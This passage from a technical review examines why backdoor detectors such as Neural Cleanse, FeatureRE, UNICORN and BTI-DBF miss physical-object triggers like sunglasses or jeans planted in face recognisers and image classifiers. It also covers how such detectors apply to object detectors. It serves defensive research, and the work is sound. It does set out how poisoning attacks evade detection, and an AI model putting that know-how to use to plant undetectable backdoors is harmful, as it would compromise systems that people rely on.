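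Photographs of faces are unusual because they have similar layouts and the trigger is always in roughly the same region. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues moved to general photographs, using their relabelled pictures from ImageNet and Open Images. They ruled out hands, eyes and other human features as triggers because these would constantly set off a backdoor.

The detector tests used six triggers: jeans, chain-link fences and doormats from ImageNet, and wheels, chairs and a second set of jeans from Open Images. Each trigger had its own small classifier, usually with ten classes. One jeans model, for example, distinguished guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, scarves, skateboards and a few other things, and was supposed to give the target label whenever jeans were also in the picture. Relabelled pictures made up about 20% of the training data.

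These backdoors were much less reliable than the ones in the face study. The models assigned the target label to 68% of the Open Images pictures that contained the trigger object and 58% of the ImageNet ones. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79% to 72% on Open Images and from 81% to 70% on ImageNet.

Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the models. This measure is stricter than the face study's, which counted any flagged class, but the score is still low, since picking one of ten labels at random would be right 10% of the time. The sample is again small. The researchers generally trained three models per dataset, each with a different target, and if they did so here, 16% is about three models out of 18.

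STRIP caught 4% of the pictures containing the trigger, which is no better than chance if its false-alarm rate was again set to 5%. Activation Clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned training pictures. Spectral Signatures found 65%, its best score in either study, but deleting the flagged pictures and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4% on average.

These results suggest that the failure of Neural Cleanse isn't limited to faces. The cause is less clear. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on more than 99% of images, while the planted trigger worked on about two-thirds. Jeans also vary more between photographs than a single bandana does, since the category covers thousands of different garments, often partly hidden behind a motorcycle or a guitar. The low score may reflect how varied the category is, how weakly the model learned the trigger, or both.

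Some of the labels were also wrong. ImageNet normally gives each picture one label, so the researchers used another model's predictions to decide which other objects were present. They chose the cut-off by checking 20 pictures by hand. At that cut-off, the model had labelled 14 objects that weren't there and missed 16 that were. Some supposedly clean training pictures must therefore have contained the trigger with a correct label, which would weaken the backdoor.

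### Untested detectors and weaker attacks

The two studies tested the same four detectors, of which only Neural Cleanse uses inversion. Wenger and colleagues considered ABS for the face study but rejected it because the public version worked only on CIFAR-10 models. Neither study tried TABOR or the K-Arm method. The results show that the best-known form of pixel-space inversion does badly on object triggers, but not whether its successors do better.

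Both studies also ran their detectors only on models with a fifth or a quarter of their training data poisoned. An attacker who can replace that much data has unusual power, and Chen and colleagues had planted glasses backdoors by poisoning about one image in ten thousand. In the face study, Wenger and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker who controlled only 10 of 75 classes, but they didn't run the detectors on the resulting models. Against those models, sunglasses, bandanas and both tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, dots 85% and tape 68%.

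Lower poisoning rates could make detection harder or easier. Qiu and colleagues found that ABS detected patch backdoors only at the highest of the three rates they tried. But a lower rate would make the poisoned photographs a minority within the target class, as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures require. The effect on Neural Cleanse is hard to guess because it depends on how precisely the model has learned the object.

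The number of people matters too. With ten employees, the median mask size is based on only ten values, and one or two unusually easy classes can make the spread wide enough to hide a real outlier. Wenger and colleagues planted working backdoors in a 500-class recogniser, so they could have tested the detectors on a larger set of classes. Their only other attack on everyday objects in that study used a yellow smiley sticker in a nine-class model. It worked about 90% of the time, but they didn't test the detectors on that model either.

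### Later tests

More recent work has studied other kinds of model and less visible forms of poisoning. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) uses temperature as the trigger for a backdoor in a system that detects cars and other objects in infrared images. Neural Cleanse works on classifiers, so to try it the researchers first had to cut individual objects out of the images and label them separately. They also tried pruning and fine-pruning, which remove neurons to weaken a backdoor and don't reconstruct the trigger. Both reduced the attack's success but made the system less accurate on ordinary objects.

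Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, collected two much larger test sets. One has 12,675 clean pictures of 100 people, plus 9,790 pictures of ten of them with one of seven trigger objects. The other covers 46 animal species and includes 1,406 pictures of cats with one of three trigger objects.

In the attacks that Wenger and colleagues studied, someone looking through the training data could notice a photograph of a visitor in sunglasses labelled as the director. The attack by Dao and colleagues removes that clue by making faint changes to a few correctly labelled photographs of the director, none of which shows the sunglasses. The sunglasses appear only when someone wears them in front of the finished system, so even inspecting every training picture would reveal no wrong labels or suspicious accessories.

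The researchers report that representative defences can't easily stop this attack because it violates their assumptions. This agrees with the earlier finding, but the attacker also poisons the data differently here, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from the object. They also found that unintended objects and classes sometimes activated the backdoor, much as hats had activated the bandana backdoors.

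Inversion also takes longer against this kind of attack. The backdoor is meant for one source class, such as a particular employee who wants the system to recognise him as the chief executive, so the defender would have to search every ordered pair of people. For 100 identities, that means 9,900 searches instead of one per person. At the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues needed on their face recogniser, this would take about 40 hours instead of 24 minutes.

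## Why does a search over pixels miss an object?

A pixel search can miss an object trigger in three ways. First, a single mask and pattern may be unable to represent an object that moves and changes appearance. Second, the optimiser may converge on something else even though a suitable mask and pattern exist. Third, the search may find a working trigger for the target class, but the outlier test may classify its mask as normal. A company with a tampered face recogniser needs to know which failure occurred because each has a different fix. The first requires searching over something other than pixels, the second requires a better optimiser, and the third requires a different test.

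Neural Cleanse flagged about 17% of the face recognisers with object backdoors, but that figure combines all three stages. Wenger and colleagues explain their detectors' failures by noting that pictures with and without the trigger activate many of the same neurons. This explanation fits Activation Clustering better than Neural Cleanse, which never compares activations.

### One object, many images

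Write φ for one combination of location, scale, pose and lighting. In that combination, a pair of sunglasses covers a particular set of pixels, *m*<sub>φ</sub>, with particular colours, *d*<sub>φ</sub>. Σ(*k*), the set of all images containing the trigger, is then roughly

$$\Sigma(k)\approx\big\{(1-m_\varphi)\,x+m_\varphi\,d_\varphi\;:\;x\ \text{a clean picture},\ \varphi\in\Phi(x)\big\}$$

This ignores shadows on the face and similar effects. Φ(*x*) is the set of combinations that could occur in picture *x*. It depends on the picture because people wear sunglasses over their eyes, which are not always in the same part of the frame. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) makes the mask depend on the image for the same reason.

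For a fixed patch, Φ(*x*) contains a single combination, which is the same for every picture, so one mask and one pattern describe the patch exactly. The sunglasses can cover different pixels in each picture, so one mask and one pattern are not enough. If they are 25 pixels tall and the next visitor's face is 25 pixels higher in the frame, the sunglasses in the two pictures have no pixels in common.

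### Patches that stop working when they move

Most patch backdoors depend heavily on the exact position of the patch. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a black-and-grey square three pixels wide. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the rate sharply, but brightening them had little effect. Flipping the whole image from left to right reduced it to about 1%. Xiang and colleagues report that a shift of even one row or column can severely weaken an attack.

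These experiments measured when a backdoor activates, not whether a detector can find it, so they don't show that pixel-space inversion fails on objects because objects move. They also show that the dependence on position comes from the training. When Li and colleagues trained new models on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped, shrunk and repositioned, the same square worked 100% of the time, even after the changes that had disabled it before. It also worked in the few printed images that they photographed from near and far, while the ordinary backdoor failed.

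The object backdoors in the face study probably resemble these more robust models. Wenger and colleagues flipped their training photographs, rotated them by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 10% of their width and height. Yao (2020) gives an earlier account of the same project in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*. Varying the brightness of the test pictures from very dark to very bright with photo-editing software had little effect on any of the six working triggers.

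### Why one view should be enough

A model that responds to the sunglasses in every position also responds to them in any one position, and the defender needs only one. The defender could take a single view of the sunglasses, use its outline as the mask and its colours as the pattern, and paste it in the same place on every clean photograph. If the model then labels all of them as the director, this mask and pattern satisfy the search. The smallest change that works can't be larger than the smallest such view:

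$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;\min_{\varphi}\lVert m_\varphi\rVert_1$$

On this argument, variation should make the search easier, because a movable object offers many solutions instead of the one offered by a fixed patch. These include small, distant views that still activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse found only one of Wang and colleagues' nine squares in a run, but one is enough for detection.

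The best evidence for the argument comes from the TrojAI competition, whose organisers randomised the location of the triggers. Tao and colleagues tested detectors on 300 of its models for classifying synthetic traffic signs, half of them clean. The triggers were solid-coloured polygons, and the organisers also shifted, tilted, blurred and relit the training images. K-Arm, which optimises the same kind of fixed mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, correctly classified 85%, 91% and 87% of the models as clean or backdoored in three rounds of the competition, compared with 50% for guessing.

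A fixed mask can therefore find a trigger that moves, though not always. TABOR scored only 55–60% on the same models, and ABS scored 62–79%. Polygons are also easier to find than sunglasses, because a flat patch of colour changes less with the viewing angle, and some of the competition's backdoors worked only in particular positions.

The argument's weak point is that it needs the same view to work in the same place on every photograph. Sunglasses pasted at a fixed height might cover one visitor's eyes and another's forehead. The published success rates are for sunglasses worn normally, so a model might not respond to a pair on someone's forehead. In the notation above, there may be no single φ that belongs to Φ(*x*) for every *x*. The random shifts in training don't solve this, because they moved the face and the sunglasses together.

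This problem was probably modest in the face study. Most of the photographs were head-on portraits, so a mask in the middle of the frame would roughly fit many of them. It could matter much more for jeans or chairs in general photographs. Variation can't be the whole reason that Neural Cleanse missed every bandana.

### Patterns that cost less than the object

The search minimises a total that doesn't depend on whether the result looks like an object. Suppose a view of the sunglasses covers 900 pixels, and scattered coloured dots with a total mask of 850 work on just as many photographs. The dots have the lower total, so even a perfect optimiser returns them.

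Sometimes the search instead finds a feature of the target class, like the antlers that Liu and colleagues found when searching for a deer trigger. For the director, it might find the shape of his eyebrows and add it to everyone else's face. It can also find an adversarial pattern, a set of pixel changes that alters the model's answer but shows nothing a person would recognize.

Adversarial patterns can be very small. Tao and colleagues changed 822 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, and a clean ImageNet model labelled 70% of unseen turtle photographs as kangaroos. Sunglasses in a close-up of a face would normally cover more of the image than that. The comparison is rough, because this pattern had to work on only one class, while Neural Cleanse needs a pattern that works on images from all classes.

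A search that returns coloured dots is a problem for a defender who wants to name the trigger, but it may not be for one who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. If a pattern even smaller than the sunglasses works for the director's class, that class should stand out more. Detection suffers if the clean classes have patterns about as small, or if the optimiser never reaches a small pattern for the target class.

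Tao and colleagues give good evidence that the optimiser fails in this way. They tested four models with a backdoor called WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. The warp changes different pixels in every picture, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. Neural Cleanse, with a detection threshold of 2, gave the models anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four. With the new optimiser and the same threshold, the indices rose to between 2.25 and 3.15, so the method detected all four.

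The researchers inspected the models and found that they had learned low-level features of the warped images, such as curly lines. A small fixed pattern could supply these features. Neural Cleanse had missed the models because its optimiser returned a large mask for the target class, even though a much smaller one existed. The published indices cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often the new optimiser would flag clean ones. Tao and colleagues didn't test real objects. On the TrojAI polygons, their optimiser improved K-Arm's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

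The optimiser in Neural Cleanse can succeed on face recognisers like those in the object study. Yao describes one successful test, on a model that recognises 65 public figures. Its builders had retrained the last few layers of a 16-layer face-recognition network, much as Wenger and colleagues did with VGG16. The trigger was a white square of 576 pixels in one corner of the image. Neural Cleanse found a mask of about 171 pixels in the same corner and flagged the model. The object study has no digital-patch comparison, and this test is the closest available substitute. However, it covers only one model, whose 65 classes give the outlier test a steadier baseline than the object study's ten.

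### Averaging over random transformations

A defender can steer the search away from patterns that depend on exact pixel positions by requiring the trigger to work after random changes. This technique is often called expectation over transformation. At each step, the defender draws a random transformation τ, such as a small shift, rotation or change of size, applies it to the mask and pattern, and measures the loss on the result:

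$$\min_{m,\,d}\;\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell\big(\theta,\;(1-\tau m)\,x+(\tau m)(\tau d),\;y_t\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The symbol 𝔼<sub>τ</sub> means the average over these random transformations. A pattern that works in only one position now has a high average loss. An object trigger should have a lower one, because the model learned it from photographs that showed the object in different positions.

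Adversarial patterns found without this averaging are fragile. When Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a clean ImageNet model, most of the triggers it found stopped working once the researchers rotated the image by 2° or shrank it to 96% of its size. They then repeated the search with random rotations of 1° and size changes of 1%. For one target class, a small bird, the new trigger worked on 80% of unaltered images, 46% of those shrunk to 96%, and none of those shrunk to 88%. Across four target classes and ten test conditions, the Neural Cleanse triggers worked 36% of the time on average, while those from the researchers' own optimiser worked 48% of the time.

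In these tests, the researchers added the trigger and then rotated and rescaled the whole picture, which is simpler than moving the trigger across the picture. They measured how robust a trigger could be but did not test whether robustness helps to tell backdoored models from clean ones, though it is reasonable to guess that it would. Xiang and colleagues build a detector on a similar idea. They identify robustness and insensitivity to position as the two properties that distinguish backdoors triggered by visible objects.

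Averaging over ten transformations of every image at every step makes the search take about ten times as long. The search that Wang and colleagues ran in 5.2 hours on a 1,283-person recogniser would take about 52 hours. The defender can instead draw one transformation per image at each step, as Li and colleagues did when training their robust backdoors, but this gives the optimiser noisier information, so it may need more steps.

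The reconstructed triggers also grow as the transformations get larger, so Tao and colleagues kept theirs small. The defender has to choose the range of transformations in advance, and two-dimensional shifts and rotations don't reproduce a head turning to the side, hair falling over a lens or light reflecting off the glass.

The search would also get worse at finding ordinary patches. If a patch backdoor fails when the patch moves three pixels, a search that moves its candidates by ten pixels will reject the attacker's trigger. The company doesn't know which kind of backdoor it is looking for, so it would have to run the search both with and without the transformations.

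### When the outlier test passes the right answer

Now suppose that the search works perfectly. For the director's class, it returns the attacker's sunglasses, with a mask of 900. The median mask is still 1,000 and the MAD is still 80, as in the earlier example, where a mask of 60 had an index of 7.9. The index is now

$$\mathrm{AI}=\frac{|900-1000|}{1.4826\times80}\approx0.84$$

This is far below the threshold of 2, so the company doesn't flag the director, even though it has reconstructed the trigger. With these numbers, the company would flag only a class with a mask smaller than about 763.

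Lowering the threshold would not help much. If the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed, about one in five would fall at least 0.84 standard deviations below the median by chance. With a threshold at that level, the company would wrongly suspect about two employees in a ten-person recogniser.

Averaging over random transformations might help if it enlarged the masks of clean classes more than the mask of the backdoored class. Suppose the clean masks all grew by 60%, raising the median to 1,600 and the MAD to 128, while the sunglasses mask stayed at 900. The index would rise to about 3.7, and the company would flag the director. Whether real masks behave this way is an open question.

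Requiring a success rate above 99% is also a problem, because some object triggers work far less often. In some backdoors that interpretability researchers have planted, the object works on only about a third of images.

If sunglasses cover 300 pixels and work on a third of the photographs, a search that must reach 99% also has to change the model's answer on the other two-thirds, where the backdoor doesn't help. There it must override people's ordinary features, just as it would for a clean class. If that takes another 600 pixels, the mask grows to 900, and the index is 0.84 again. The reconstruction may include the sunglasses, but most of the mask is unrelated to them.

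If the defender required a success rate of only 30%, the director's mask would shrink to about 300, but the masks of the other classes would shrink too, because changing 30% of the answers is easier for every class. Wang and colleagues found that the exact success threshold made little difference to detection, but their triggers all worked at least 97% of the time, so their finding is weak evidence about a trigger that works a third of the time.

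Xiang and colleagues reconstruct a pattern for each pair of classes and test for a backdoor using the largest share of images that the pattern can make the model misclassify, instead of the size of the mask. They report that this test outperforms two existing detectors on visible triggers, such as a tennis ball added to a photograph of a dog. These triggers were added digitally, so they varied less than real objects would.

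Weak triggers may partly explain the low detection rate for jeans and chairs. They explain the face study poorly, because the objects in its detector tests were reliable triggers. Weak triggers could account for that study's result only if a single pasted view of an object triggered the backdoor much less often than the object did when someone wore it.

### Is the object simply too large?

The simplest explanation for the missed objects is their size. Large triggers need large masks, and the outlier test flags small ones. Yao gives this explanation for an early run of the face experiment, in which Neural Cleanse flagged only the outline tattoo, the one of the six tested objects that changed the image least.

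The results that Wenger and colleagues published a few months later don't fit this explanation, because Neural Cleanse missed every model with an outline tattoo trigger but flagged most of those with dot stickers. Both sets of results come from the same research group and use the same threshold, but the object that stood out in the first was among the least detectable in the second. The early run reports only one index for each object, so the difference could come from chance in the search's starting point, or from changes in the models or photographs.

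Yao groups the dots and tattoos as small triggers, and the bandana and sunglasses as large ones. In the later results, Neural Cleanse flagged about 6 of 30 models with small triggers and 1 of 20 with large ones. All six small-trigger detections were of dots, and tattoos were detected no more often than the large triggers, so the difference may not be an effect of size.

An object's area also sets only an upper limit on the mask's size, and Neural Cleanse reconstructed some patches on faces at a fraction of their original size. Yao suggests that a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the size penalty removes any pixels the model doesn't need. The mask for a bandana could likewise be small if the model had learned to respond to one fold or part of its print.

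Some large patches are detected too. Wang and colleagues detected patches covering up to 39% of a face image. A bandana over the lower half of the face might come close to that limit, so size may have contributed to the missed bandanas. A small tattoo is well below the limit, so the missed tattoos need another explanation.

Dots and tape are flat areas of uniform colour, which a mask and pattern can reproduce easily. The tattoos have finer detail, and the look of the bandana and sunglasses changes more with folds, reflections and the angle of the head. These differences would explain the order of the detection rates better than size does, but this is a guess based on six objects and about ten models for each.

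### Which causes have direct evidence

The clearest demonstrations all involve digital triggers. The WaNet results show that a poor optimiser can miss a backdoor that a better one finds with the same threshold. Wang and colleagues' test of large squares on traffic signs shows that the outlier test can miss large triggers. The TrojAI results suggest that movement alone does not make a trigger undetectable.

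All three causes are inferences when the trigger is a real object. Wenger and colleagues report that the anomaly scores for the bandana, sunglasses and tattoos were often well below the threshold of 2, so a slightly lower threshold would still have missed most of them. A low score could mean that the search found only a large mask for the target class, or that the masks for the other nine people varied too much for any class to stand out. To tell which, the researchers would need to report the size of each mask and how well each reconstructed trigger worked.

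Defenders have used raw inversions to guide a search through real objects, which is some evidence that the pixel search finds useful information even when the outlier test flags nothing. This suggests that the test causes at least some of the misses. Changing the test alone might expose those backdoors, but it won't help with a tattoo trigger if the optimiser never found a small pattern for it.

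## Can inversion be repaired by changing what it searches over?

Two photographs of the same sunglasses from different angles may share few pixel values. But if both trigger the backdoor, the face recogniser must at some point turn them into similar activations. Some researchers have therefore extended the search from pixels to feature space, the activations of the model's inner layers.

### FeatureRE

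FeatureRE, a method from Wang, Mei and colleagues (a different group from the Wang and colleagues behind Neural Cleanse), starts from an argument about triggers that work on nearly every picture. If the model outputs "director" no matter who wears the sunglasses, some of its activations must determine the output by themselves, and the activations that describe the wearer's face must not affect it. The researchers describe the first group of activations as orthogonal to the second.

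They checked this idea on CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of digital trigger. In each model, they selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. These neurons' combined activation was similar in most pictures with the trigger, whatever else the pictures showed, and different in clean pictures.

To look for such a group in an unknown model, the defender splits the model in two at its last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan a picture for local patterns. The first half, *A*, turns a picture into activations, and the second half, *B*, turns activations into an answer. The defender then solves

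$$\min_{F,\,u}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\Big(B\big((1-u)\,A(x)+u\,v\big),\;y_t\Big),\qquad v=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}\;u\,A(F(x))$$

The feature mask, *u*, sets which activations to replace, and the feature pattern, *v*, holds their new values. As before, *X* is the set of clean images and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the candidate class. *F*, a neural network that edits images, is the main difference from Neural Cleanse. Unlike brightness, activations have no natural limits, so a search over activations alone could return values that no image would produce. FeatureRE avoids this by taking the values in *v* from edited images.

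The search has three limits. The edited pictures must stay close to the originals, the masked activations must vary little from one edited picture to the next, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. It runs as follows:

1. Edit a batch of clean pictures with *F*, run them through *A*, and average the masked activations to get *v*.
2. Insert *v* into the activations of the unedited pictures, run *B*, and calculate the loss for the candidate class.
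3. Adjust *F* to lower the loss, adding a penalty if the edited pictures break either of the first two limits.
4. Adjust *u* in the same way, adding a penalty if it covers too many activations.
5. After up to 400 rounds, flag the class if inserting *v* sends more than 80% of the pictures to it.

A last step uses a separate published method to tell planted backdoors from patterns that occur naturally in clean models.

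Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with older methods, giving each method ten clean images per class. For every trigger type in the table, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Trigger | FeatureRE | ABS | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 93% | 83% | 50% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 93% | 78% | 73% |
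| A different generated pattern for each image | 95% | 58% | 55% |

K-Arm, which searches over pixels, was perfect on patch triggers but missed every filter trigger. FeatureRE did well on all four and was reasonably fast, taking about nine minutes per model on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

FeatureRE is attractive for object triggers because *F* can change each picture differently. In principle, it could put sunglasses over each visitor's eyes, wherever they are in the frame, which a single mask and pattern can't do.

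However, the limit on editing may be too tight for this. FeatureRE measures the mean squared difference between the edited and original pictures and caps it at 0.15. Before measuring, it divides the brightness of CIFAR-10 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. Suppose that dark lenses lower a pixel's brightness from 0.6 to 0.1. If they cover a share *p* of the picture, the limit requires

$$p\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.2}\right)^2\le 0.15,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\le 2.4\%$$

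Sunglasses in a close-up of a face would usually cover more than that. The search may not need whole lenses, since a smaller dark shape might produce the same activations. The defender can also raise the limit. When Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.35, which would let the lenses cover 5.6%, FeatureRE caught all 20 backdoored models in one test, up from 19, but it also flagged three of the 20 clean models, up from one.

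FeatureRE also reached accuracies of 90% or more on a ripple pattern and an invisible noise pattern, but its evaluation included no photographed objects.

### UNICORN

Some triggers are complicated as changes to pixels but simple in another description of the picture. A regular ripple across an image alters almost every pixel. If the image is written as a sum of waves, the same ripple alters only one or two numbers. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, search for the description as well as the trigger. They write a triggering image as

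$$x'=\varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\varphi(x)+m\,d\big)$$

Here φ transforms a picture into another set of numbers, and φ<sup>−1</sup> turns those numbers back into a picture. (Earlier, φ stood for the viewing conditions.) The mask, *m*, and pattern, *d*, apply to those numbers. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse.

UNICORN uses two neural networks to approximate φ and its inverse, and trains them together with the mask and pattern. The search minimises the loss for a candidate class under four constraints:

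- Transforming a picture and then reversing the transformation must give back nearly the same picture.
- The mask must be small.
- The triggering picture must look similar to the original, according to a standard measure of visual similarity.
- A small part of the model's activations must be enough to produce the target class, whatever the rest contain.

To test the last constraint, UNICORN takes the activations for a triggering picture, keeps about 10% of them, and replaces the rest with activations from a clean picture of something else. At the company's door, this would mean combining a few activations from a visitor in sunglasses with most of the activations from another visitor without them. If the model still answers "director", the constraint holds. The researchers point out that without this constraint, the search may return a general transformation that changes the model's answers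 but has nothing to do with a backdoor.

Sunglasses might be represented by one mask and one pattern if a transformation turned and resized every face so that the eyes were always in the same place. The transformation would also have to record the original pose, or the second network couldn't reverse it. Finding such a transformation from a small set of clean pictures looks difficult, and one for jeans or chairs is harder to imagine, because they have no standard position in a photograph.

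The similarity constraint, which requires the pictures to be nearly identical, could also exclude the real trigger. Wang and colleagues include it because they assume attackers want their changes to go unnoticed, but a visitor in sunglasses doesn't need to hide them.

*UNICORN* tests its method on nine models and eight attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The triggers were a patch, a blended image, a ripple, three photo filters, warping, and a reduction in the number of colour levels. On average, the reconstructed triggers worked on 95.60% of images. As in the FeatureRE experiments, every trigger was a digital edit, so neither method was tested on real-world objects.

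*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls UNICORN a robust solution, citing the 95.60% figure. But that figure is the success rate of reconstructed triggers on backdoored models, so it gives little information about false alarms. A search this flexible might also find effective triggers in clean models.

### BTI-DBF

BTI-DBF, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, begins with the features that the model needs for ordinary pictures and looks for the backdoor in what is left. *BAN* (2024), a paper on a competing detector, describes its two steps. In the first, the defender finds a feature mask, *u*, by solving

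$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{x\in X}\Big[\ell\big(B(u\,A(x)),\,y\big)-\ell\big(B((1-u)\,A(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where *y* is the correct label of each clean picture. The activations inside the mask should be enough to recognise people, and those outside it should be useless for that purpose. In the second step, the defender reconstructs a trigger that leaves the first group of activations nearly unchanged and changes the second as much as possible.

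Neither step requires the defender to choose a candidate class, so one search could replace the separate searches for every employee. The defender could then find the target class by checking whether most of the altered pictures receive the same label.

*BAN* points out that the first step doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the search can set every mask value to 1. The first loss term is then small, because the model keeps all its activations, and the second is large, because nothing remains outside the mask. This satisfies the formula but leaves no features to check for a backdoor. *BAN* replaces the step with its own way of separating the features and reports that this solves the problem.

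Later tests show that BTI-DBF's success depends on the type of trigger. *REFINE* (2025) found that it reconstructed a patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended image looked very different from the real trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a checkerboard pattern covering the whole image, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The altered images fell about evenly into all the classes, so they did not reveal the target class. The paper suggests that BTI-DBF needs the trigger and the ordinary content to occupy different parts of the image.

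*REFINE* concludes that defenders should avoid inversion because they know too little about the trigger to reconstruct it accurately. This argument is stronger for removing triggers from incoming pictures, which is *REFINE*'s purpose, than for detection, where an inaccurate reconstruction can still identify the right class.

Sunglasses cover only part of a face, so the difficulty with the checkerboard shouldn't arise. But the first step of BTI-DBF could still go wrong, because some people in the face study wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, and activations that respond to eyewear probably helped the model to recognise them. BTI-DBF would class those activations as ordinary and then look for a trigger that doesn't change them, so its search would tend to avoid sunglasses.

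### Do object triggers have activations of their own?

All three methods assume that a backdoor uses features separable from the ones the model uses for ordinary pictures. This can be true despite the correlations that Wenger and colleagues reported between activations for clean and triggering photographs. Suppose that sunglasses completely change 5% of the activations, the most that FeatureRE's mask can cover, and leave the other 95% alone. If all the activations vary by similar amounts, the correlation would still be about 0.95, higher than any Wenger and colleagues reported.

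The correlations are therefore inconclusive, and the backdoored models' performance is better evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, a model that mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones will either make more mistakes on clean pictures or respond less reliably to the trigger. An attack they designed to mix the two reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 94%.

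If this reasoning holds for objects, the face study's results are mixed. In the VGG16 models, the six successful objects were reliable triggers and barely lowered accuracy, which suggests the features were separable. In the other two networks, the dots and tattoos lowered accuracy at least as much as the attack designed to defeat FeatureRE did.

The backdoors triggered by jeans, chairs and similar objects had both symptoms, and their success rates were below the 80% that FeatureRE requires before it flags a class. FeatureRE would probably do better on the face models than on these. But the inference is weak because small training sets and wrong labels can also lower accuracy.

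FeatureRE was less accurate on clean-label backdoors, in which every poisoned training picture has its correct label. Its accuracy was 85% on 20 CIFAR-10 models, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the backdoor features were highly mixed with ordinary ones. Dao and colleagues' attack with real accessories also keeps the labels correct, so FeatureRE may be less accurate on it too.

Even if an object trigger has separable features, a clean class may also have separable features. If an employee always wears heavy black glasses, a small group of activations could make the model label almost any picture as him. FeatureRE's final step would have to distinguish this natural pattern from a planted one, and FeatureRE tested that step only with digital triggers.

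More encouragingly, the TrojAI final report describes how researchers working on a method called GRASP found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around pictures that contain the trigger. Small errors in the reconstructed trigger then matter less, which makes the search easier. A model trained on sunglasses in many positions might tolerate even larger errors, but this is a guess about objects based on work on inversion in general.

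### Backdoors in object detectors

An object detector is a model that finds ordinary things in a picture, such as cars and pedestrians, and draws a labelled box around each. To avoid confusion, "scanner" here means a tool that looks for backdoors. A backdoor in an object detector doesn't need an object trigger, and most of those described below have patch triggers.

SSD, a common object detector, first produces 8,732 boxes for an image 300 pixels wide. Each box has a position and a probability for every class. The model then discards boxes with low probabilities and those that duplicate a better box, leaving about eight in a typical photograph. A trigger can make the model mislabel an object, miss it, draw its box in the wrong place, or report an object that isn't there.

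*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains how this complicates inversion. Discarding boxes is an all-or-nothing step, so an optimiser can't calculate how a slight change to the trigger would affect the final output. The defender also doesn't know which boxes the trigger affects or where in the scene the trigger has to be. When the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse and two similar methods to object detectors, each took around 50 hours per model on average.

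An overlapping team had found another problem a year earlier. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, examined a backdoored model in which 84 boxes surrounded the object under attack. The true trigger affected only about ten of them. Suppose that the trigger makes those ten boxes certain of the target class, while the other 74 give it a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>. The average loss is

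$$\frac{10\times 0+74\times 23.0}{84}\approx 20.3$$

because −log(10<sup>−10</sup>) is about 23. The attack works, since one convincing box is enough, but the loss suggests that it has failed. An optimiser that lowers this average will spend most of its effort on boxes that the backdoor never touches. The opposite happens when the trigger is supposed to make an object disappear. Most of the boxes already count as background, so the loss can be close to zero while the object remains visible to the model.

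*Django* solves this by giving the boxes different weights. Apart from an exponent on the probability, the loss for box *k* is

$$\ell_k=-\,\mathrm{IoU}_k\;g(p_k)\,\log p_k$$

Here, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the box's predicted probability for the target class, and IoU<sub>*k*</sub> measures how well the box overlaps the real object, from 0 to 1. The function *g* is a bell curve that gives the most weight to boxes whose predictions are beginning to shift towards the target class, and less to those whose predictions don't respond or have already changed. Its centre starts at 0.1, and the search adjusts both the centre and the width as it runs.

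Django also reduces the number of class pairs it has to search. Even when the trigger is absent, a backdoored model tends to give objects in the attacked class a slightly raised score for the target class, so Django keeps only the pairs for which this happens often. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, this cut the average number of pairs from 6,320 to 93.

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from the TrojAI competition and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six combinations of model type and image collection, Django scored between 0.875 and 1.0, while Neural Cleanse scored between 0.53 and 0.70 even with the shortened list.

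The triggers were polygons with three to eight sides and random colours and textures, and they covered at most 0.7% of the picture. The researchers say their work focuses on triggers of this fixed kind. A bandana or a pair of jeans would be far larger and would change shape.

### Searching over fewer shapes

FeatureRE and UNICORN allow the trigger to take more forms than Neural Cleanse does, while ODSCAN allows fewer. ODSCAN assumes the trigger is a small patch close to the object it affects, and searches for a polygon by adjusting eight numbers that control the outline, along with the colours inside.

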